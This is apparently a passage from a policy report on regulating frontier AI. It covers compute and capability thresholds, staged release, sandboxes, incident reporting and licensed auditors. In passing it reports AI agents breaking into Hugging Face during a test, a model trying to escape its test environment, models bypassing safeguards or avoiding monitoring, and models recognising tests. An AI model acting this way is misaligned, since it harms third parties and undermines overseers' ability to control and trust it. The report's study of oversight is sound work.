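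OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing limits on loss instead. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This would account for more efficient training but not for reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A limit on loss alone might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Kaplan would rather combine tests of the finished model's abilities and its skill at escaping monitoring with a measure of how much AI research is done by AI.

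### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

A capability threshold sorts models by what they can do in tests. It is usually part of an if-then commitment, a promise to take a specific safety measure if testers find a specific ability or risk. Anthropic published the first major framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The June 2026 executive order also selects models by capability, using a classified cyber benchmark.

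A developer first describes an ability that would be too dangerous without better protection, such as helping someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and then designs a test for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a test in which novices attempt the main steps of a simulated attack, some with a model and some without.

The trigger needs a number and a rule for inconclusive results. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards if its model raises novices' success rate by at least 15 percentage points. In a trial with 50 people in each group, 5 succeed with a search engine and 15 with the model. The measured increase is 20 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 35, so the true effect could be above or below the trigger. A cautious company would act unless the trial ruled out an increase that large, while a less cautious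 one would wait for proof of one. Anthropic took the cautious approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for weapons risks.

OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level, and during development for one that reaches "Critical". The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to define at least one tier of risk that no current model has reached and to estimate when their models will reach it (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The Shanghai AI Laboratory has proposed a similar system for Chinese developers, with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop a release.

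Some abilities have no simple test. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. An outsider would struggle to tell from the published version whether a model had crossed a threshold for automated research.

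### Promises under competition

Developers have both tightened and loosened their frameworks. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In May 2025, shortly before Opus 4 triggered its security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went furthest in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause.

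Critics conclude that AI companies' safety promises are weakest when they matter most, because a company is most tempted to loosen a promise when keeping it would mean losing customers. Mengesha (2026) observes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that clauses tied to competitors' behaviour relax commitments without reducing the resulting danger. Poorly set thresholds add to the pressure, because people inside the company will want to weaken a threshold that repeatedly raises false alarms.

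Developers reply, as Kaplan did for Anthropic, that one company stopping achieves little if its rivals continue. OpenAI also attached conditions to its escape clause. The company must confirm that the risks have in fact changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to loosen its requirements quietly, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

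The developers' argument is a good reason for one company to want an escape clause, but it is an even better reason for a law that binds all developers. SB 53 partly does this by requiring a developer to follow its current framework, but the developer can still replace that framework with a weaker one, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Mengesha suggests a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file their if-then plans. Some might also post a bond, which they would lose if a trigger was met and they failed to act. A bond would have to be very large to outweigh the profits from a leading model, but the registry would at least let competitors see what the others had promised.

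### Comparing the errors

Each way of sorting makes different mistakes. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Sorting rule | Harmless systems burdened | Dangerous systems missed | Ease of evasion | Cost of applying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Many, where a listed area includes simple tools | General-purpose models that cause harm outside the listed areas | Moderate: describe the product as doing a minor task | Moderate, mostly legal advice |
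| Training computation | Large models with few dangerous abilities | Efficient or specialised models below the line | Easy close to the line | Very low for the developer |
| Developer size | Safe products of large companies | Dangerous models from small companies | Hard, if the law counts affiliates | Very low |
| Measured capability | Few, if the tests are good | Models with abilities that tests fail to find | Moderate: choose weak tests | High: weeks of expert work |

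A developer whose model is just over a computation threshold may be able to get under it with little effect on performance. The hypothetical model with a trillion parameters would drop below California's threshold if its developer cut the training data from 17 trillion tokens to 16.5 trillion. Under the 2020 scaling law, using 3% less computation would raise the model's loss by only about 0.15%. A developer could also use a large model to teach a smaller one, whose own training might stay well under the threshold.

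Capability is the measure closest to what governments care about, and it has the fewest built-in errors. But it is also the most expensive to assess, and it depends on tests that a model may recognise as tests. Using it alone would bring back the original problem of having to test every model. The cheaper rules work better as a first filter, provided the threshold is low. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more models than California's 10²⁶, but a few days of automated tests could clear most of them. Only the rest would need several weeks of testing by experts.

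A low threshold places little burden on developers if crossing it leads only to a quick test, but a heavy one if it leads to an audit. The industry group Chamber of Progress has warned that rules based on the cost of computation could cover harmless models, a concern that is more serious when every model above the line faces the full set of duties. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to carry out California's SB 53, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions that will shape the state's approach for years.

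A regulator also needs a way to find dangerous models that the filter misses. The Commission's power to designate models below 10²⁵ helps, but someone has to notice them first. Random checks could help too, but with the same effort, testers would learn far more by checking recent models just below the threshold, where there might be only a few hundred, than by sampling the two million models on Hugging Face. If they sampled 100 of those two million and found nothing dangerous, up to 3% of them, or 60,000 models, could still be dangerous by the rule of three.

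## Releasing in stages while evidence builds up

Screening can miss a dangerous system, and even weeks of testing leave some faults undiscovered. Staged release limits the resulting damage by opening a system to more users only as evidence about its safety builds up. After each stage, the developer or a regulator reviews what happened and decides whether to widen access, keep it the same or withdraw the system.

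Suppose a new AI assistant has a hidden fault that seriously harms one user in 10,000 (the figures here are invented). Releasing it to 10 million people at once would harm about 1,000 of them. If the developer released it to 30,000 people first, the fault would harm about three of them and have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. A first stage of only 1,000 users would probably reveal nothing, and the developer might widen access with false confidence.

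### What staging needs in order to work

Releasing a system in stages helps only if its harms appear before the next stage begins. A fault that takes a year to hurt anyone will not appear in a six-week trial, however many people take part. Some economic models favour early adoption because people learn from use, but people learn little from a stage that ends before the harm begins.

Staged release also depends on someone noticing the harm. If monitoring catches only half the cases, the developer in the example needs 60,000 first-stage users for the same 95% chance of finding the fault. KQED reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing.

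Finally, the developer has to be able to undo the release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or change the safeguards for every user at once. It can do neither once it has published the model's weights (the parameters learned in training), because anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards.

Limiting who receives a model's weights offers weak protection. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. OpenAI had found a partial solution in 2019, when it published four versions of its GPT-2 language model, from smallest to largest, between February and November. It could not recall the smaller versions, but it could have withheld the larger ones if people had misused the smaller ones.

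Early users may also differ from later ones. A company that first offers a hacking model to security teams will learn whether the model helps them, but not much about what criminals would do with it. The company still needs experts to attack the safeguards before releasing the model more widely.

### Driverless cars in California

California makes driverless car companies go through three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rewrote the rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires at least 50,000 test miles in each testing stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. A company also needs a safety case covering its hardware, software and operations. Truck makers can count up to 400,000 miles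 driven in other jurisdictions towards their total of 1 million, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

The mileage requirement for cars is low. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 50,000 miles in 20 hours. By the rule of three, driving that far without a crash rules out only crash rates above about one per 17,000 miles, roughly 30 times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's figures. The minimum can expose a very bad system, but judging whether a car is safer than a human driver requires the safety case and the record from later stages.

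In practice the stages have taken years. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received a permit to test with a driver in 2015 and a permit to test without one in October 2020. California's Public Utilities Commission, which separately regulates paid rides, let Cruise charge for driverless trips during limited hours in June 2022. On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed paid service throughout San Francisco at any time of day.

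A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked the company to halve its fleet during the agency's investigation, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. On 2 October, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had first shown officials video that ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection had often interrupted it and nobody had told the officials what they were missing. In 2024 Cruise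 admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. It never resumed driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

The suspension kept a dangerous fault from spreading to a larger fleet, but it came 22 days after the crash, and the regulator had depended on the company for much of its evidence. The 2026 rules require companies to report more data, including data on system failures, hard braking and stuck vehicles. These events can reveal a problem before it injures anyone.

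The rules also let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, speed, location or operation in bad weather without suspending its permit. When California banned driverless Waymo cars from freeways in November 2026, the company's service continued on other streets. In an emergency, local officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their vehicles to leave within two minutes. The DMV can still revoke a permit over an "unreasonable risk", but Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) notes that the regulations do not define the term.

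### Updating medical AI within agreed limits

California's permits control how widely a company can operate a system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses predetermined change control plans to set how far a manufacturer can alter an AI medical device after approval. Without a plan, a manufacturer usually has to apply again before making a significant change. The FDA aims to decide on most ordinary device applications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer. A company that wanted to improve its software every three months could therefore spend most of the year under review.

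Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on using them for AI two years later. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the original device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the agreed method and the results meet the agreed standard.

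Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from a new make of scanner. Before releasing the update, the company would have to test the retrained software on 1,000 scans not used in training and show that it still detected at least 92% of strokes. If the software detected only 90%, the company could not release the update under the plan. Using the software to detect tumours would be a new purpose and would need a separate application.

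One early plan covered Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in 2020 to help medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. There is little published evidence on whether such plans have brought improvements to patients sooner or made devices safer. The time saved is easy to see, but the FDA gives up the chance to examine each update before it reaches patients and relies on the company to run the tests honestly.

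A similar plan might suit some changes to a frontier model. A developer could agree in advance how to test a new filter that blocks dangerous answers, then install the filter without another review. Further training is harder to cover because it can change abilities that aren't in the plan. A general-purpose model also lacks the single task and fairly clear measure of success that a stroke detector has.

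### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product with a limited number of users, under a regulator's supervision and sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened one for financial products in 2016, and regulators in many other countries copied it. Companies usually test for up to six months. Before a trial starts, they agree with the FCA on how many customers can take part, how to protect them and what would count as success.

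The FCA's sandbox has also produced some of the best evidence on how these schemes affect investment. In a 2020 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Ouarda Merrouche compared companies that entered the sandbox with similar companies that never joined or joined later. They found that entrants raised about 15% more capital over the next two years and were about 50% more likely to raise any capital at all. Smaller and younger companies gained most, which suggests that the regulator's involvement reassured investors who knew little about them.

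However, the FCA chose its entrants, accepting 50 of the 146 companies that applied in the first year. Comparing similar companies reduces the resulting selection bias but may not remove it, because officials could have identified promising businesses using information that isn't in the data. More investment also does not show that the products were safer.

The evidence on time to market is weaker. The FCA reported in 2017 that about 90% of the companies in the first group that finished testing were moving towards a wider launch, but it did not say how many would have done so anyway, or how soon.

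The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox in operation. A company using a sandbox agrees a test plan with the authority and receives a report at the end, which it can use to help show that it complies with the Act. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined under the Act for breaches during the test, but it is still liable for harm to other people.

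The 2026 amendment moved the deadline for these national sandboxes from August 2026 to 2 August 2027, as Cooley explains. It also created an EU-level sandbox that gives priority to small and medium-sized companies. If a country opens its sandbox on the day of the deadline, companies will have only four months to use it before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin. Under the original timetable, the sandbox deadline and the start of those duties fell on the same day. Spain started early and selected 12 high-risk systems for its first group in 2025, but that is too few to measure an effect on investment or safety.

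Britain's medicines regulator runs a sandbox called AI Airlock, which tested four medical products in its first round. In the United States, Texas lets companies test AI for up to 36 months with some state rules suspended, and Utah negotiates separate agreements with companies.

One of Utah's agreements, announced in January 2026, lets Doctronic's AI system renew certain prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system can handle that class by itself. This is an unusually clear rule for moving to the next stage. But even if all 250 renewals are free of errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. Monitoring therefore needs to continue after the doctors' review ends.

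### Access levels for frontier models

Frontier developers can vary both who uses a model and what it will do for them. Anthropic did both with its Mythos models in 2026:

| Date | Model | Who could use it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 150 organisations | Access limited to selected partners |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public | An older model answers queries on some risky topics |
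| 9 June | Mythos 5 | A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Lifted in some areas |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | The public | Strong protections for cybersecurity and biology |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Organisations approved for cybersecurity or biomedical work | Access only after verification |

The figure of 150 comes from TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). In each generation, Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards and who can use them. On 30 November, Anthropic added verified security teams in the US public sector, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

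Anthropic took 63 days to go from the restricted preview to a public model, and the two differed mainly in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company set the safeguards cautiously, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests. They came into effect in fewer than 5% of sessions, and a user who triggered them still got an answer from the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. This restricts the public much less than withholding the whole model. Anthropic later adjusted Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*.

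Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two verification programmes for Mythos 5.2, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Verification can show who a customer is and what they plan to do. It is less useful for predicting whether an employee will misuse the model or lose control of an account, so the developer still has to monitor approved users.

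No outside rule determined when Anthropic could widen access. The company judged its own safeguards, partly on evidence from government testers, and the government intervened separately through export controls. OpenAI's 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 also ended without a published standard for success. Anthropic reports that its partners used the restricted models to secure important software, which is a benefit of early access. But outsiders cannot tell how many attacks the restrictions prevented, because they do not know what criminals would have done with the unrestricted model.

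### Reporting what goes wrong

In a staged release, the people who decide on the next stage need a way to learn about failures. Within a company, they can do this through monitoring. Regulators usually depend on incident reports, which California and EU law now require.

| Rules | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
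| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed its safety chapter | Serious incidents, sorted by type of harm | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

Providers of high-risk systems in the EU will have similar deadlines, from 2 to 15 days, once their duties begin. Under SB 53, large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. They must send these summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

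The Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, an official from the emergency office told a hearing on 10 August 2026, according to Mission Local. SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
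- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the last category seemed likely to apply. The agents were taking a hacking test, but OpenAI had not designed it to provoke deception. The Institute for Law & AI thought it "far from clear" whether the break-in had to be reported under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. A rule that requires reports only after deaths or injuries will miss many warnings, so California's driverless car rules also require data on hard braking and system failures.

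A short reporting deadline does not help if the developer doesn't know what its model has done. SB 53's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so OpenAI's 15 days would not have begun while only Hugging Face knew about the attack. SB 53 also requires the emergency office to let members of the public report incidents, so a victim can report an attack before the developer does, though it may not know whose model was responsible.

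The public has learned almost nothing from the compulsory reports so far. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law (statute text, Counsel Stack), and the state's yearly anonymised summaries don't begin until 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025). Secrecy may make companies more candid, and it protects details that attackers could use, but it also keeps other developers from learning about faults they may share. NASA has long collected confidential reports of aviation near misses and published them without names. Removing names would protect AI developers less, because an informed reader could often guess which of the few leading developers was involved.

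Most of what people know comes from voluntary disclosures and journalists. In September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had, for example, bypassed safeguards or tried to avoid monitoring. The episodes included a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users, but most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies, and some came from tests meant to make models misbehave.

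Readers can't easily interpret a total number of incidents unless they know how many runs it came from. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in which it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, 200,000 similar runs would produce 3,000 attempts, even if security controls stopped all of them. A useful report would therefore include the number of runs, how serious each type of incident was and whether the developer's own monitoring caught it.

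The summer's incidents have increased support for broader reporting. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. In November, the California governor's office released recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If legislators adopt both, the state could act on a report without waiting for the developer to withdraw its model.

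### Objections to learning from real use

Critics say that staged release turns the public into test subjects. People can decide not to use an experimental chatbot or ride in a driverless taxi, but the pedestrian whom the Cruise car dragged had not agreed to the risk, and neither had Hugging Face. Supporters reply that a full release would expose the same bystanders and many more. That is a good argument for staged release over full release, but not for starting a trial before the laboratory tests are finished. Besides keeping the first stage small, companies owe bystanders other protections, including enough insurance to compensate anyone they injure.

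Early access can favour large companies too. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that Anthropic's first Mythos partners included Apple and NVIDIA. This choice made sense for security, because repairing software that millions of people use protects all of them. That justifies using the model to find flaws in that software, but not to develop new products before smaller rivals can. A developer could limit early access to defensive work and publish its criteria for choosing partners. The EU goes further by giving smaller companies priority in its new sandbox.

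The objection about pressure is harder to answer, because each stage creates customers who want more access and investors who expect growth, while the evidence may still be limited. California's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise expand its service over the objections of San Francisco officials, who said driverless cars were getting in the way of emergency crews. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after it had considered existing safeguards insufficient. Anthropic can reply that it had built better safeguards in the meantime, and that a fixed waiting period would have ignored this progress.

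Setting the conditions in advance makes it harder to give way to this pressure. A plan could specify how many uses the developer must observe, what rate of harm would stop the expansion, and who makes the decision. It should also specify what happens if the results are inconclusive. Holding access at the current level is the cautious choice, but it can keep a useful system from people indefinitely if nobody collects the missing evidence.

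A hold therefore also needs a stated condition for ending it. When OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, it told Axios that it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards and improvements in alignment. It did not say what result would justify that confidence, so outsiders could not judge whether a later restart was too early or too late.

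## Who does the checking: outside auditors and licensed verifiers

The developer of a frontier model usually judges whether the evidence from one stage of a release justifies the next, and it also profits from a wider release. AISI and CAISI check some of this work. Several new laws and proposals would give more of the checking to private auditors, and some would have the state license those auditors.

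### Developer, state or private auditor

The table gives a rough judgement of how the three compare.

| | Developer | State | Authorised private body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows its own models best | Strong on weapons and cyberattacks, but pays less than companies do | Can pay more than government and bring in specialists |
| Access | Complete | By agreement, unless a law compels it | By contract, unless a law compels it |
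| Independence | Profits from a favourable result | Does not depend on sales, but answers to politicians | Depends on who chooses and pays it |
| Speed | Can test throughout development | Often starts when the model is nearly finished | The same, but can hire faster |
| Capacity | Large teams and ample computing power | More than 100 technical staff at AISI, fewer at CAISI | A few dozen people at a typical evaluator |

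In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that private organisations should carry out most audits, while governments set minimum standards and supervise the auditors. They think governments will struggle to hire enough specialists, and that private auditing keeps power over AI from concentrating in one institution. Several of them work for organisations that test or insure AI, which would gain business from wider auditing.

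Using outside assessors reduces the conflict of interest but does not improve the tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still notoriously difficult to build.

### How an audit would run

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as the use of non-public information to check a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards. For example, an auditor might check a developer's claim that its new model will not help amateurs carry out serious cyberattacks.

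The auditor and the developer would first agree on the scope. It should cover more than the new model, because an accurate finding about one product can give a false picture of the company. The public version may be well protected while staff use an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. Thieves might also be able to steal the model's weights and run it without safeguards. An audit of released products would have missed the incidents of July 2026, in which agents caused harm during tests.

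The auditor would need access to the model with and without its safeguards, the safety case, the test records and the staff who made the decisions. To protect trade secrets, the auditor could work on the developer's premises or in a secure computing environment. Either arrangement should also keep the developer from watching the tests. If the developer withheld something without good reason, the auditor should count that against the developer.

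The auditor would rerun a sample of the developer's tests, have specialists attack the safeguards, and ask staff whether they follow the written procedures. The auditor would also confirm that the tested model is the one customers use.

The developer could correct factual errors in the draft opinion, but the final report would record the developer's objections and the auditor's response. The report would also state what the audit left out and how much confidence it justifies. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full text. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed as fair.

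An auditor's opinion can go out of date within days, so it should lapse when the facts behind it change. If the developer loosened a filter or gave the model a new tool, the auditor would have to look again. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing matters such as company culture once or twice a year, reviewing major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring the running system automatically.

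### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence readers can place in a finding of "no serious problems found", because both a three-week test and a three-year investigation can end with one.

| Level | Time | Access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
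| 2 (moderate) | Months | Several systems, samples of training records, incident history, staff across the company | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years | All models, and any decision or process | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, with checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody yet knows | Several million dollars a year |

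Level 1 was the highest level that assessments had reached by December 2025, and few had reached it. One of the first was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as an early goal for the leading companies. They thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026 and level 3 possibly by early 2027, if investment began soon.

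METR's October 2026 assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic looked at the company's work as well as its models. A level 2 audit does this too, but looking at both is not enough to qualify, because level 2 also requires months of work and direct checks of the company's evidence. Level 4 is meant for cases such as an arms-control agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

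The costs are rough guesses, but a leading developer could easily afford any of them. Access and skilled people are harder to obtain.

### From regulatory markets to California's SB 813

If governments rely on private auditors, someone has to decide who is qualified. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators that could achieve them. Every company covered by the scheme would have to hire one, but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and could change them without waiting for a new law.

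Verifiers could also compete by being lenient, so the government would have to check their results and withdraw licences from those that failed. Checking results is feasible for common accidents but much harder for rare disasters. If a verifier had ten clients for five years and none of them caused a catastrophe, that record would, by the rule of three, rule out only a yearly risk above 6% per client.

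Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making private oversight voluntary. A developer that met a private body's higher standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball would have the body oversee the whole company, because models change almost weekly and a definition based on one model is soon outdated. The protection might not cover harm that agents cause on their own, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

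Fathom (2026), a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, has led the campaign for independent verification organisations. These are private bodies that a government authorises to check AI systems or developers against set safety outcomes. In October 2026, Fathom announced a council of former governors, national security leaders and AI experts to promote the idea. It also sponsored California's SB 813, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

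Legislators weakened SB 813's legal protection as the bill moved through the legislature. The March 2025 version gave immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under the May version, a court would only have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise (Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*.

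A June 2026 draft of California's law would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law instead requires an existing agency to publish criteria for verifiers by 1 January 2028 and to hold working groups on standards. California adopted the licensing part of Hadfield and Clark's idea, but not the set outcomes that AI systems have to meet or the requirement that developers hire a verifier.

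SB 813 revives outside evaluation, which SB 53 mostly left out. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents the law as carrying out advice on such evaluation from the governor's expert panel. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered ones from auditing compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws.

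BSA, a software industry group, opposed them. It wanted legislators to establish where independent verification is necessary before regulating the verifiers, and it feared that the state would favour particular test methods too early. The concern about test methods is reasonable because tests in this field go out of date quickly. The argument for establishing the need first is weaker after the summer's incidents, at least for frontier developers.

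Unlike California, Illinois requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors. In July, Fathom welcomed Congress's FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification.

### Why a developer would pay for an audit

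A voluntary scheme needs to give developers a reason to join. Suppose a developer expects to pay $20 million a year in damages because customers misuse its model. A certificate that cost $1 million and halved those payments would reduce its damages by $10 million a year.

But the same protection can make the developer less careful. Without the certificate, a safeguard that cost $15 million a year and prevented all the misuse would be worth buying, because it would save $20 million. With the certificate it would save only $10 million, so the developer would skip it unless the verifier required it. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits. They think the case for protection is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even the best safeguards could not have prevented.

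Insurance could give developers an incentive to be audited without reducing what victims can claim. Insurers could charge audited developers less or refuse to cover the others. They have a reason to demand strict audits, because an insurer that trusts a lenient one loses money when the claims arrive. Some insurers have started to exclude harm from AI, which makes any policy that covers it more valuable.

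However, an insurer cares about losses only up to the limit of its policy. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $500 million or $10 billion. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for the everyday risks of using AI, and less well for the poorly understood risks of developing frontier models.

Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026) records a February 2026 panel at which Shana Mansbach of Fathom added a third incentive. A school choosing between two products might prefer the one with a seal of approval. Hiroki Hibuka, a Japanese law professor, doubted that executives would pay for audits without a clear economic benefit, and suggested that governments buy only verified AI. This could matter more in California than the legal benefit of SB 813, because a developer cannot know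 in advance how much weight a court will give an audit.

### What has gone wrong with paid checking

SB 813 lets a developer pay its verifier at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. A verifier may still fear that it will lose the next contract if its report is unfavourable. Other industries have had serious failures under similar arrangements.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could switch to another agency if they disliked a rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

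Employees who check their own company's products can face internal pressure, as happened in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees carry out much of its certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators obtained, 39% of the employees who responded reported possible undue pressure. AI developers that assess their own models before release put their safety staff in a similar position.

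Europe's system for certifying medical devices is the closest parallel to licensed AI verification. Governments authorise private "notified bodies", and each manufacturer chooses and pays one. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants that secretly used cheap industrial silicone. PIP knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. A level 1 or level 2 AI audit could fail in the same way, because neither can reliably detect a determined effort to deceive the auditor.

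AI auditors may find it even harder to stay independent because there are so few frontier developers. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%. Many AI experts also own shares in the companies they might audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they are auditing and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

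### Ways to make auditors more independent

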